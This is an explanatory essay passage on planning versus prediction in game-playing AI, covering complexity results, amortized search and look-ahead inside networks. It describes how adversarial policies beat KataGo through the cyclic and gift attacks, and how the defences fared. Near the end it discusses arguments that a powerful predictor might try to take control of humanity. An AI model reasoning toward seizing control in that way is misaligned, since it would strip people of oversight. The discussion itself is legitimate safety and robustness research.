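These failures belong to particular algorithms, so a better algorithm might avoid them. But in 1993 Anne Condon, Joan Feigenbaum, Carsten Lund and Peter Shor proved more generally that approximating some PSPACE-hard quantities is as hard as computing them exactly.

One such quantity comes from the formula game. Let the planner's score be the fraction of conditions that are true at the end, and let v be the highest score it can guarantee, so v = 1 exactly when the planner can make the whole formula true. In the three-variable example from the second section, v = 1, but if the planner had to choose z before seeing y, v would be 2/3. Condon and colleagues showed that, for some constant c below 1, it is PSPACE-hard to distinguish games with v = 1 from games with v below c. A polynomial-time algorithm that always estimated v to within a small enough percentage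 would therefore imply that P = PSPACE.

The usual reduction to TQBF doesn't prove this, because it can produce formulas in which the planner fails by a single condition out of thousands, and a rough estimate of v wouldn't distinguish this failure from success. Condon and colleagues used a debate in which two sides take turns writing long strings of bits, one arguing for "yes" and the other for "no". A judge then reads only a fixed number of randomly chosen bits. If the correct answer is "yes", the first side can always convince the judge. If it is "no", the second side can make the judge reject with at least some constant probability.

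The judge needs so few random bits that it has only polynomially many checks, so writing each check as a few conditions gives a formula of polynomial length. The fraction of conditions that hold reflects the probability that the judge accepts, so a wrong claim fails a constant fraction of them instead of just one. The same researchers proved a similar result for games in which the opponent moves at random.

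Unless P = PSPACE, the theorem also rules out a polynomial-time program that plays both sides of every such game nearly optimally. Playing the program against itself would give a final score close to v, because each side's near-optimal play would keep the other from doing much better than v.

A planner can still approximate many particular games, or do well on the positions that usually arise. The theorem is also compatible with sparse sampling. If γ and the required accuracy are fixed, only a fixed number of future moves matter much, so the exponent H doesn't grow with the problem. With γ = 0.9, a reward 100 moves away counts for less than 0.003% of its undiscounted value. In the hard formula games, the whole reward comes after the last move and isn't discounted.

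### Attacks on Go programs

Go programs are a practical test of how much a missing guarantee matters. In Go, two players take turns placing stones, and a player captures a connected group by occupying every empty point next to it. KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, combines a neural network with Monte Carlo tree search in a similar way to AlphaZero. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained other programs, called adversaries, to beat KataGo.

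An adversary could run KataGo's network on any position but couldn't see its weights. The adversary started with random weights in its own network, played against a frozen copy of KataGo, and learned only from its own moves. During its search, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. These predictions ignored KataGo's search, but simulating that search in full would have multiplied the computation by the number of visits KataGo makes. Training began against older, weaker versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger versions with more search.

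The first adversary got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the scoring rules. It was trained with 0.13% of the compute used to train KataGo, and it won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search. Wang and colleagues then blocked KataGo from passing while a pass could still affect the result, and this adversary lost all 1,000 test games.

Training a new adversary against the repaired program produced the "cyclic" attack. The adversary leads KataGo to form a large ring of stones, then surrounds and captures it. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at over 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. Training this adversary took 14% as much compute as training KataGo. It won 97.3% of games against the original program playing at 4,096 visits per move, a setting at which KataGo is already much stronger than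 the best human players.

More search helped KataGo, but not much. The adversary's win rate fell from 97.3% at 4,096 visits per move to 82% at a million and 72% at ten million, which takes over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware. The last two figures each come from 50 games, so they could be off by about 12 percentage points, but the drop is clear. In ordinary play, according to KataGo's training site, doubling the program's speed may add 150 to 250 Elo points, enough to win roughly 70% to 80% of games. Going from 4,096 to ten million visits is more than eleven doublings, but it lowered the adversary's win rate by only about 25 points.

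The adversary plays Go badly enough that amateurs can beat it. Its strategy is designed to attack a known opponent and has no worst-case guarantee. Without further training, it still won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. A Go expert who co-wrote the paper learned the attack from the game records and won over 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot online. He also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start.

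### Attempts to defend KataGo

Starting in December 2022, KataGo's developers began 0.08% of its training games from positions where the cyclic attack was under way. The original adversary soon won almost no games. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the new networks, and it recovered much of its success with a slightly different cyclic attack.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences against new adversaries. The first was KataGo's own training on cyclic positions, which had become more extensive by then. The second was nine rounds of alternating training, in which an adversary searched for a new attack and KataGo was then trained to resist it. The third replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board layer by layer, with a vision transformer,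 which can relate distant points directly. Some researchers had suspected that convolutional networks were bad at recognizing large rings.

| KataGo-style program under attack | Visits per move | Adversary's win rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 network, trained on cyclic positions | 4,096 | 47% | Wang and colleagues |
| Same network | 100,000 | 17.5% | Wang and colleagues |
| December 2023 network, more such training | 4,096 | 65% | Tseng and colleagues |
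| May 2024 network, trained on further attacks | 65,536 | 56% | Tseng and colleagues |
| Network after nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% | Tseng and colleagues |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% | Tseng and colleagues |

Every defence in the table failed against an attacker who could adapt, though more search helped. A companion article, *Beyond the Board* (2024), reports that the adversary's 65% win rate against the December 2023 network fell to 27% at 65,536 visits. The table doesn't show whether KataGo became more or less robust over time, because the adversaries differ in design and in how long they trained.

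The defences also made some attacks harder. One new adversary won 81% of games against the nine-round network at 512 visits, using less than 5% of that network's training compute. At 4,096 visits it won only 4%, and further training stopped helping. Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any fixed attack took little compute. Finding each new attack was the bottleneck in the nine rounds, where the attacks took 18 times as much compute as the defences.

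Another adversary exploited a weakness unrelated to rings. KataGo needlessly let it capture two stones, as if KataGo could then capture one back, but a rule against repeating earlier positions made the recapture illegal. This "gift" attack won 91% of games against the December 2023 network at 512 visits but worked less well when KataGo searched more.

### Results from later networks

Later research has focused mainly on networks that combine both designs. Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, alternated convolutional layers with transformer layers. In 24 games supplied by Wang and colleagues, the combined network reduced the cyclic attack's probability of success from 70.44% to 23.91%. It was also stronger in ordinary play, winning 60.9% of games against a set of KataGo networks, compared with 53.6% for a purely convolutional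 network of the same depth. But the attack was fixed, and the earlier defences also worked against fixed attacks, so this result doesn't show that the combined network would survive an adversary trained against it.

KataGo switched its training games to transformer networks in August 2026. The developers describe them as stronger and more efficient than all previous models, but their announcements contain no results against adversaries, and apparently nobody has published an attack on the new networks. Since the vision transformer failed in 2024, the new design may not have solved the problem either.

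In July 2026 the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, beat KataGo 2–1 with a two-stone handicap in his favour. The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) reports that some analysts had thought he might need six stones. In the deciding game he concentrated on territory and avoided fighting, and his estimated chance of winning never fell below 95%. Nothing in the account suggests a cyclic attack. The match is weak evidence about KataGo's ordinary strength, because it lasted only three games and Shin began each with an advantage. He said afterwards that he couldn't be confident of beating KataGo consistently on the same terms.

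Shin also remarked that KataGo doesn't take desperate risks when it is behind. This is a natural weakness in a planner that assumes strong replies. If every move loses against perfect play, minimax gives no reason to prefer the move that a human opponent is most likely to answer wrongly.

### A limit of approximate planning or a fault in the networks

Much of the evidence points to the networks and how they learned as the source of the weakness. Amateurs can easily learn to handle the ring positions, so recognizing the danger doesn't require an enormous search. In the discussion of *Beyond the Board*, a KataGo developer explained that rings are rare when the program plays itself, so the network sees too few of them to learn the many ways they can arise. Rings differ in size, the space inside them, the safety of the group they surround and much else, so a network that has learned to handle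 one combination may fail on another.

The developer gave a similar explanation for the gift attack. The rule about repeated positions almost never affects the best move, and in these positions the network's predictions didn't change when he switched to another version of the rule. The mistake is only two or three moves deep, so search corrects it more easily than the ring mistakes.

Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is part of the cause, because a program that plays only against itself may never learn about positions that neither side would choose. They suggest training against a wider variety of opponents, or letting a program update its defences while attackers are still looking for weaknesses. Nothing proved so far rules out success, since a program could still make mistakes somewhere but be so hard to exploit that nobody could find a reliable attack.

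Go on an n-by-n board is PSPACE-hard, so any fast evaluation function must make some mistakes unless P = PSPACE, but that doesn't explain why these mistakes were so easy to find. The hardness result implies nothing specific about the 19-by-19 board, and it gives no reason to expect that a program stronger than any human will overlook a danger that an amateur can see. Human players also plan approximately, and they don't share this weakness.

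The lack of a guarantee still matters, because neither KataGo's search nor its win rate against ordinary opponents revealed the weakness. The search relied on the same network that evaluated the rings incorrectly, and Wang and colleagues found no sign that anyone had exploited the weakness in the years of public use before their attack.

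## Learning a policy so as to search less

A program that searches before every move usually discards the results once it has moved, and in the next game it may have to analyse the same position again. A player of the ten-move example game could avoid this by searching the whole tree once and writing down a winning strategy, if there is one. The strategy has 341 decision points (1 + 4 + 16 + 64 + 256). Storing which of the four moves to make at each one takes two bits, or 682 bits in total. Every later game takes five look-ups and no search.

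The table covers only the positions that the strategy can lead to. A player that might have to take over someone else's game needs an entry for every position where it is the first player's turn, or 1 + 16 + 256 + 4,096 + 65,536 = 69,905 entries. In longer games, even the smaller table becomes impractical. A neural network can replace the table by computing a move from the position, using a fixed number of adjustable weights. It gives a move even for positions that nobody has searched, but the move may be wrong.

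### The search-and-train loop

AlphaZero trains its network on the results of its own searches. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (Braun, 2026) describes how this works in a small chess system trained on one machine with eight graphics processors. The network starts with random weights. For each position, it outputs a probability for every legal move and an estimate of who will win. Monte Carlo tree search uses both outputs to select which moves to examine, and it records how many times it visits each move.

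Suppose the network gives move A a probability of 60%, B 30% and C 10%. The search finds a strong reply to A and shifts most of its visits to B. After 800 visits, the counts are 200 for A, 560 for B and 40 for C. These shares of 25%, 70% and 5% become the training target for the network's move probabilities, and the result of the finished game becomes the target for the network's estimate of who will win.

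Training adjusts the weights to reduce the error −Σ π ln p, where π is a move's share of the visits and p is the probability the network gave it. In the example, the error starts at 1.09 and reaches its minimum of 0.75 when the probabilities equal the visit shares. The network then gives B the highest probability without any search. The next search starts from these better probabilities, so it can use its visits to examine B more deeply, and the resulting visit shares become the next training targets.

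A system that always played the moves it rated highest would learn about very few positions. Braun therefore adds random noise to the move probabilities and starts about half the games from stored positions that still have promising alternatives to explore.

In two and a half days, the system played 3.25 million games and ran about 100 billion simulations. That many simulations would be enough for only a million moves at 100,000 simulations per move, the deepest search Braun tested. The trained network can play any number of moves with one evaluation each.

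The trained network predicts which moves a search would visit and who will win. But a program that plays the top predicted move behaves much like a planner, because the search chose the moves in the training examples for their consequences. Most of the comparison between moves took place during training, and the network reuses the results.

### How much search a network replaces

A network can also guide a smaller search. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017), which introduced AlphaZero, reports that it examined about 80,000 chess positions per second, while Stockfish, the conventional engine it beat, examined 70 million. AlphaZero's network took much longer to evaluate each position but directed the search to far fewer positions.

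Early results also showed that the network was much weaker without search. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) describes a stark gap in AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's 2017 Go program. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024) measured the gap in chess for AlphaZero and for an older, convolutional network from Leela Chess Zero. The table shows their ratings and Braun's. The ratings for AlphaZero and Leela can be compared with each other but not with Braun's, because Braun used different opponents.

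| Network | Searches per move | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | none | 1,777 |
| AlphaZero | 400 | 2,470 |
| Leela Chess Zero | none | 2,292 |
| Leela Chess Zero | 400 | 2,858 |
| Braun's network | none | 1,658 |
| Braun's network | 100 | 2,456 |
| Braun's network | 1,000 | 2,925 |
| Braun's network | 10,000 | 3,114 |
| Braun's network | 100,000 | 3,251 |

A difference of 800 points means that the stronger player should score about 99%. Braun's network gains almost that much from its first 100 searches, but only 137 points when the number of searches rises from 10,000 to 100,000. Each rating comes from 100 games and could easily be off by 50 points, but that wouldn't change the pattern.

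*Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) measured how much training it takes to replace a given amount of search in Hex. Jones trained about 200 AlphaZero-style networks on boards from 3-by-3 to 9-by-9, saved 2,800 versions of them at different stages of training, and played these against one another. On the 9-by-9 board, ten times as much training compute made up for about a fifteenfold cut in search. Search can be cut this way until only a single evaluation of the network remains.

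Extra training is worthwhile if the agent will play enough moves. Suppose training has used as much compute as a million moves of search. Training ten times as long uses as much again as nine million moves of search and saves 14/15 of the search on each move, so it reduces total compute after about 9.6 million moves. Jones had expected search to need much less compute than training to improve play, and was surprised that the two could be exchanged at such similar rates. Jones thinks the likely reason is that a search has to find a good move in only one position, while training has to improve the network's play in all of them.

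Training also gets harder as the game gets larger. The compute needed to reach perfect play rose about sevenfold each time the Hex board gained a row and a column. If that continued, an 11-by-11 board would take 49 times as much compute as a 9-by-9 board, and a 19-by-19 board about 280 million times as much.

According to *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024), other researchers have found that ratings also rise with the logarithm of training compute in Connect Four and Pentago. Evidence for a similar trade-off in language models was still limited when *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) appeared.

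### Chess without search

Ruoss and colleagues tested how well a network could play chess without a search tree. They took 10 million games from the website Lichess and used Stockfish to evaluate every legal move in every position, spending a twentieth of a second on each move. This produced 15.3 billion estimates of the probability of winning and would have taken a single processor about 24 years. They then trained a transformer with 270 million weights to predict the estimates. Their program uses the network to rate each legal move and plays the one with the highest rating.

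The program reached a rating of 2895 in fast games against people on Lichess. It also solved 95.4% of 10,000 puzzles. Only 1.33% of the puzzles' starting positions appeared in the training data, so memorization can't explain the result. Against other programs it was rated only 2299, more than 400 points below the version of Stockfish it had learned from. Ruoss and colleagues suggest that its two ratings may differ because the two groups of players are hard to compare, because people tend to resign lost positions that a program would play on, or because programs punish tactical mistakes more severely.

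The rating against people calls for some caution. Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026), in *Beyond Search-Imitation*, avoid calling such networks "grandmaster" because nobody has tested them in slow tournament games, and because players of equal strength have much higher ratings online than in tournaments.

Ruoss and colleagues had to patch two weaknesses in the program. It receives only the current position, so it can't detect when a move would repeat a position for the third time and allow a draw. It also had trouble finishing games it was winning, because the training data gave every forced checkmate a 100% chance of winning, whether it took three moves or five. The program could therefore switch from one winning plan to another without completing either. When the network rated all its top five moves above 99%, the program played Stockfish's choice instead. The program that earned the ratings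 therefore did use some search, but only in games it was already winning.

Jonsson, Haslum and Bäckström, in *Towards Efficient Universal Planning*, describe a small problem with the same kind of failure. An agent has to turn on switch p, and switch q is irrelevant. When q is on, the agent's planner returns a plan to turn q off and then p on. When q is off, it returns a plan to turn q on and then p on. Either plan works if the agent carries it out in full, but an agent that looks up a new plan after every action will turn q on and off forever. If the agent always stores the first action of a shortest plan, each action brings it one step closer to the goal, so the loop can't occur.

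Playing without search is also not necessarily fast. Ruoss and colleagues call their models impractically slow, and the largest needs one evaluation for each legal move. In *Chessformer*, Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) estimate that it uses 427 billion arithmetic operations for each move it plays. They trained a new network on games in which Leela had searched 600 positions per move, and designed its layers around the geometry of the board. The network reached a rating of 2374 using one evaluation and 7.6 billion operations per move, about 1/56 as many as Ruoss and colleagues' largest model.

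The new network is still far weaker than an engine with search. In Ruoss and colleagues' tournament, Leela's older network was rated 2858 with 400 searches. The ratings come from separate tournaments, but both are anchored to the same 270-million-weight model, so a difference of almost 500 points is unlikely to be due to chance. Replacing a convolutional network with the new one also made the full Leela engine more than 100 points stronger, so better predictions made search more effective as well as partly replacing it.

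### Why imitating a search falls short

Miłosz and colleagues give two reasons why a network that imitates a search isn't the best possible player when it plays without searching. First, the number of visits a move receives reflects how the search divided its effort, which is only a rough guide to the best move for a player that can't search to check it. Second, the training games come from players that search, but a network playing alone makes different mistakes and reaches different positions.

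They tested the network from *Chessformer* on positions with a forced checkmate. It had to choose correctly at every step of the solution.

| Moves to checkmate | Positions solved |
|---|---|
| 1 | 99.9% |
| 2 | 98.8% |
| 3 | 92.6% |
| 4 | 77.2% |
| 5 | 58.0% |

The network solves fewer of the longer puzzles partly because they give it more chances to make a mistake, but it also finds the first move less often. It solves 58.0% of mates in five and 77.2% of mates in four. If a correct first move turns a mate in five into a typical mate in four, the network finds that move about 58.0/77.2 = 75% of the time. By the same reasoning, it finds the first move of a mate in three 94% of the time. A single pass through the network performs the same number of steps however long the solution is, while a search can continue until it finds the checkmate.

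Miłosz and colleagues then let the network play against itself without search and trained it on the results. They penalized it for giving up moves that the original network had considered promising, so that it would keep trying them. After 2,000 training steps, its accuracy on mates in four had risen from 77% to 81%, and its rating by 12 to 17 points, with a margin of error of about 8. The rating gain is small, and these results come from the best of many configurations, which probably beat the others partly by luck.

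A version trained only on puzzles had the highest puzzle accuracy in the study, 96.8% compared with 93.9% for the original network, but its rating was about 258 points lower. Puzzle accuracy is therefore a poor measure of how much search a network can replace, because most positions in a game have no single winning move.

### Look-ahead inside the network

A network can itself do some planning within a single pass. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), Jenner, Kapur and colleagues examined Leela's network in positions where it rates one line of play as clearly best. From its internal activity, they could predict the best move two turns ahead with 92% accuracy. Altering the activity on the squares of future moves also had an unusually large effect on the move the network chose, which suggests that it was using this information.

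Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found that the network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead and consider several lines of play, but that its look-ahead varies greatly between positions. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) presents similar evidence for an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. The agent appears to form and evaluate plans internally, even in some levels with more boxes than its training levels had.

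These results make planners harder to distinguish from predictors. A network trained only to forecast a planner's moves may learn to compare their consequences, because that improves its forecasts. But its look-ahead has to fit into a fixed number of layers, and later layers can override the result. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Miłosz et al., 2025) reports that, in the puzzles it studies, the intermediate layers often find the winning move and the final layers then replace it with a safer one.

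*Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes a position in which White can checkmate in one move by taking a pawn with the queen. A search that looked one move ahead would find the checkmate, but the network gives it a probability of only 28.8% and prefers a pawn capture, at 35.8%. The researchers trace this to features that give too much weight to defensive concerns around the pawn on g2, which push the network towards a more cautious move.

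### The limit on small and fast policies

Planning researchers have long argued about how much a stored policy can achieve. Marcel Schoppers proposed "universal plans", which assign an action to every state so that an agent can react without planning. Matthew Ginsberg objected, using a counting argument, that almost all interesting universal plans would take up far too much space. For example, the example game has 4^341 (or 2^682) strategies, but there are fewer than 2^682 descriptions shorter than 682 bits, so no scheme can describe every strategy more briefly than the table does. Schoppers replied that real problems have structure, so short descriptions are possible. "Copy y", the winning strategy in the three-variable formula game, supports his view.

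Counting strategies can't rule out a simple one that works, because an agent needs only one good strategy and that one might be simple. Jonsson and colleagues therefore asked whether every planning problem with a short description and no opponent has a small, fast universal plan that reaches the goal whenever it is reachable.

A policy is easy to make fast or compact if it doesn't have to be both. A decision tree can store the best action for every state and find it by checking each condition in turn. With 100 conditions, this takes 100 checks, but the tree has 2^100 leaves. A short program can instead compute a new shortest plan in each state and output its first action. This program needs little memory, but it saves no planning and can take exponential time.

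To show that a plan probably can't have both properties, Jonsson and colleagues encoded all 3-SAT formulas with n variables into one planning problem. The problem has a marker for every possible condition with three terms, of which there are at most 8n³. The agent can set each variable to true or false only once. It can switch on a condition's marker if one of the condition's terms is true. The goal is to have every marker on.

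To represent a particular formula, the starting state has the markers on for every condition the formula doesn't contain. The agent can reach the goal exactly when some assignment satisfies the formula, and it never needs more than 8n³ + 2n actions, which is 8,020 for 10 variables. The actions and the goal are the same for every formula of a given size, so one universal plan works for all of them. Anyone with that plan could test a formula by following the plan for 8n³ + 2n actions and checking whether all the markers were on.

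If the plan were always small and fast, for each n there would be a small program that quickly solved every formula with n variables. Richard Karp and Richard Lipton proved that the polynomial hierarchy would then collapse to its second level, Σ₂ᵖ, meaning that problems with any fixed number of alternating ∃ and ∀ blocks would be no harder than problems with two. Most theorists believe the hierarchy does not collapse.

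A similar argument applies to games with an opponent. A circuit is a fixed arrangement of "and", "or" and "not" gates, and one pass through a neural network with weights of limited precision is a circuit. Suppose that in every formula game the planner can win, some circuit of polynomial size plays a winning strategy. The planner can then win exactly when

∃ circuit C ∀ sequences of replies r: playing C against r makes the formula true.

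A computer can check one such game in polynomial time by running the circuit each time the planner has to move. The question has only one ∃ followed by one ∀, so TQBF and every other problem in PSPACE would be in Σ₂ᵖ. Deciding a game with many alternating moves would then be no harder than deciding one with a single move and reply.

The argument holds even if each game has its own circuit and finding that circuit takes unlimited effort. So unless PSPACE equals Σ₂ᵖ, some winnable games have no polynomial-size network that plays them perfectly, regardless of training. Adding a search with polynomially many simulations doesn't help, because the network and the search together still form a polynomial-size circuit.

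Jonsson and colleagues found a partial solution for planning without an opponent. Small, fast universal plans exist for a restricted class of problems, which is still PSPACE-complete, if the plans may choose actions at random. But the time limit applies to each action separately, so the agent may need a very large number of actions, which a game of fixed length doesn't allow. In experiments, neither their randomized planner nor a standard one was consistently faster.

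### Familiar and unfamiliar positions

Like the other worst-case results, the circuit argument does not show where a particular network will fail. In practice, networks fail more often in positions unlike those in their training data.

In *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025) trained a network to predict Stockfish's best move, after removing from the training data all positions with more pieces of one type than a player starts with, such as three white queens. The network chose Stockfish's move in 56% of ordinary test positions, 30% of real positions with extra pieces, and 2% of artificial boards crowded with knights and rooks. It still made legal moves in 97% of the positions with extra pieces and on 90% of the crowded boards, so it had learned the rules much more reliably than it had learned to play well.

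The decline was smaller in puzzles with a single clearly best move, where unfamiliar sets of pieces reduced agreement with Stockfish from 70.5% to 67.7%.

The network also played full games against five weakened versions of Stockfish. It came third of six in standard chess and fifth in Chess960, which starts with the back-row pieces shuffled. In Horde, where White has 36 pawns and no king, it came last against a version of Stockfish adapted to the game. The engines could apply the same search to each game's rules, while the network had to rely on patterns from standard chess. Against people and programs on Lichess, its rating in Chess960 was about the same as in standard chess, perhaps because people rely on familiar patterns too.

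A learned policy therefore probably saves the most computation in tasks that an agent repeats many times under similar conditions. In such tasks, a network trained once can replace hundreds of searches per move with some loss of strength, or make a small search as strong as a much larger one. In an unfamiliar position, the agent may have to search again to play equally well, and the network's estimates don't always show when this is necessary. During the cyclic attack, for example, KataGo's estimates of its winning chances were high.

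## How much slower a planner is than a predictor

Suppose a planner and a pure predictor use the same world model. The model is a program that takes the history and the agent's next action and returns a probability for every possible next observation. Each call to the model takes time c. The predictor makes one call and outputs the probabilities. The planner calls the model for each action it could take now, then for each action it could take after each possible observation, and so on up to its horizon.

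With |A| actions and |O| possible observations, a planner that looks m steps ahead has (|A||O|)^m futures to consider, where a step is one action and the observation that follows. Examining all of them takes

N = |A| (1 + |A||O| + (|A||O|)² + … + (|A||O|)^(m−1))

calls. The planning overhead is therefore (N − 1)c, plus the cost of scoring the futures and comparing the scores.

In the ten-move example game, the planner has 4 actions per turn, the observations are the opponent's 4 possible replies, and the game lasts 5 steps. That gives 16^5 = 1,048,576 futures and 279,620 calls to the model. If a call takes a millisecond, the predictor finishes in a millisecond and the planner in nearly five minutes. A sixth step would raise the planner's time to about 75 minutes. A faster model would speed up both equally, so the ratio would hardly change.

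Part of the gap exists because the predictor looks only one step ahead. To give exact probabilities for the end of the game, assuming a fixed sequence of actions, a predictor would have to follow every possible reply, which takes 1 + 4 + 16 + 64 + 256 = 341 calls. The planner makes 820 times as many calls because it also has to compare its own choices.

*A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* (Veness, Ng and colleagues, 2009) describes an agent that plans and predicts with the same model. The agent approximates AIXI, a mathematical ideal of an agent that learns to act in any computable environment. AIXI predicts by weighting every program that fits its past observations, giving shorter programs more weight, and plans by searching ahead through those predictions. Veness and colleagues note that the time for a full search grows like (|A||X|)^m, where A is the set of actions, X is the set of combinations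 of observation and reward, and m is the number of steps searched ahead. They call this unacceptable for all but tiny values of m.

One approximation replaces the full search with a version of UCT, in which each simulation follows a single sampled future. A thousand simulations of five steps take about 5,000 calls to the model, or five seconds at a millisecond each. The designer can therefore choose how long planning takes, but the search is no longer exact. The time per call still matters. If the model combines the forecasts of 1,000 candidate models, each call may have to run all 1,000, and the planner makes thousands of calls.

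### Planning with predicted replies

A planner that can predict the opponent's reply to every move only has to compare its own choices. In the example game this leaves 4^5 = 1,024 lines, which take 4 + 16 + 64 + 256 + 1,024 = 1,364 calls. That is about 99.5% fewer calls than it would otherwise need, but the planner loses its worst-case guarantee.

Searching again after each reply brings the total for the game to 1,812 calls. The planner can then react to a wrong prediction, but it can't take back a move that was good only against the predicted reply.

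*Single-Agent Planning in a Multi-Agent System* (Zhu and Lin, 2025) describes how an agent can deal with opponents it doesn't know beforehand. The agent starts with a list of possible opponent types and updates their probabilities after each move. Suppose a bold opponent attacks on 80% of its turns and a cautious one on 20%, and the two are equally likely at first. After two attacks in a row, the probability that the opponent is bold is 0.64/(0.64 + 0.04) ≈ 94%.

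Modelling opponents takes extra computation. One method that Zhu and Lin analyse solves a separate planning problem for every combination of opponent types, and ten opponents with three possible types each give 59,049 combinations. They assume that the opponents don't learn during the game. In their route-planning experiments, with up to 50 agents, a simple class of planners that they call "safe-agents" did well in most cases while using much less computation.

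### How hard the opponent is to predict

The value of c depends on what the model has to predict. A program that forecasts the tides doesn't need to plan, because the sea doesn't choose among actions. Weather forecasts require enormous amounts of computation, but all of it goes into simulating physics.

Predicting an opponent that uses at most T steps of computation per move takes at most about T steps, because the predictor can run the opponent's program. It may take far fewer steps if a stored policy can reproduce the same moves. But the predictor needs the program and its inputs, and nobody has a program for a human player. If the opponent makes random choices, a single run yields only one possible move, and estimating a move's probability to within five percentage points takes roughly 400 runs.

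When the opponent is a planner, running its program includes running its search. A predictor that copies a planner with 279,620 calls per move therefore needs almost the same amount of computation as the planner. This is why the adversary that beat KataGo didn't simulate KataGo's search.

We have no such bound on T for a perfect player, which makes a winning move whenever it has one. Suppose a polynomial-time program could always name such a move in the formula game. We could let it play both sides, as with the near-optimal program discussed earlier, and find out who wins by checking whether the formula is true after the last move. For 100 variables, this takes only 100 predictions. A fast predictor of perfect play would therefore decide TQBF in polynomial time, which is impossible unless P = PSPACE. The same argument applies to a predictor that outputs probabilities, if it gives a winning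 move the highest probability whenever there is one.

This confirms Taylor's remark about predicting opponents, in the discussion of *Decision theory and zero-sum game theory, NP and PSPACE*. On this task, a pure predictor has no speed advantage, because an agent with access to one could play perfectly by making the predicted move, with almost no extra computation.

### Cheap probabilities

A predictor can make useful forecasts about a position without solving it. Its forecasts are calibrated if, for example, events it gives a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. It can be calibrated by grouping positions by easily computed features and reporting how often the positions in each group have led to a win.

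Suppose the planner can force a win in 600 of 1,000 positions. It has more pieces than its opponent in 500 of the positions, and can force a win in 450 of these. It can force a win in 150 of the other 500. The table compares three forecasters by their mean squared error, counting a win as 1 and a loss as 0.

| Method | Forecasts | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore the position | 60% for all | 0.24 |
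| Count the pieces | 90% or 30% | 0.15 |
| Solve the game | 100% or 0% | 0 |

All three are calibrated, but they differ in how well they separate won positions from lost ones. The first method is useless for choosing a move because it gives every move the same score. Counting pieces helps, but when two moves both lead to positions with a 90% forecast, the count doesn't show whether either position is among the 10% that lose, and finding out can require search.

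A predictor can also learn which opponent it is facing with little total error. Veness and colleagues prove a bound for a predictor that mixes candidate models and shifts weight towards those that have predicted well. If one of the candidates is the true model and starts with weight w, the expected squared gap between the predictor's probabilities and the true ones, summed over all future predictions, is at most ln(1/w). With 1,000 equally weighted candidates, this total is at most 6.9, even after a million predictions.

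The bound gives no such protection if every candidate is a poor model of the opponent. Unless P = PSPACE, no polynomial-time model predicts perfect play in every game, so the errors may keep accumulating against a perfect player. Forecasts that are well calibrated on average over ordinary games can also be badly wrong when an opponent chooses the positions, as KataGo's were during the cyclic attack.

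### Deciding what to compute

The comparison so far has assumed that the predictor makes one fixed calculation. In *Dreams of Friendliness* (2008), the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that a very powerful predictor couldn't work this way. He was responding to proposals for an "oracle", an AI that would answer questions and so, its proponents said, wouldn't need goals.

Yudkowsky replied that such a system needs goals to decide how to think. It has to plan what information to acquire, choose efficient ways to solve problems and find the right answer among all possible ones. He thought people overlook this because answering a question can feel effortless. Someone who looks at a watch and says "7:30" doesn't notice any goal, but they wanted to answer, and they bought the watch to tell the time.

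In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter (2025) examine this argument for systems trained to predict what people would do. In their version, predicting very well sometimes requires deciding where to direct attention, and those decisions must serve the goal of predicting accurately. The part of the system that directs attention would recognize that most goals are easier to achieve with complete control over humanity, so it would try to take control.

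Their objections concern the attempt to take control. Making an accurate prediction is a short-term goal, and the attention-directing part can pursue it only by using its beliefs about what its choices do. Until the prediction is complete, those choices have visible effects only inside the computation. In the simplest model that fits this experience, they affect nothing else. A model in which they also affect the outside world needs an extra component to describe effects that have never occurred, so Cohen and Hutter expect the system to favour the simpler model.

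This reply depends on the system preferring simple explanations and on the computer working as designed. Yudkowsky claimed only that it would be hard to build an oracle that behaved as intended, not that an oracle was impossible.

Cohen and Hutter don't dispute the claim that accurate prediction requires choosing what to compute. If the claim is true, a strong predictor may have to compare the likely benefits of different calculations, even though it doesn't choose its forecast for the forecast's effects. It would then have to do some of the computation that slows a planner.

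I think the claim is plausible, but it gives little indication of how much extra computation is needed. A predictor with time to examine 100 chess positions may do better if it uses a tenth of that time to choose which 90 to examine. During training, a network can also learn a rule for directing its computation and later apply it without comparing alternatives, so most of the extra computation happens before the system is in use.

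In 2023 Yudkowsky made the related point that a system able to simulate a person reasoning about means and ends must be able to reason that way itself. Cohen and Hutter answer that simulating a plan doesn't execute it. A subroutine might work out which emails a person would send to have computers manufactured, but nobody receives the emails unless something sends them. They also observe that human planning is "a bit lazy", so a system that imitates people has to reproduce only that limited kind of planning, which takes far less computation than optimal play.

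### Doing the work in parallel

The formula (N − 1)c measures total work. The delay can be much shorter if each line of play has its own processor, as in the 20-round example from the first section. For a game of n moves with b choices at each, the delay is then proportional to n times the time needed to make one move and compare b results, so minimax finishes in polynomial time. But this needs exponentially many processors, and the total work is no smaller.

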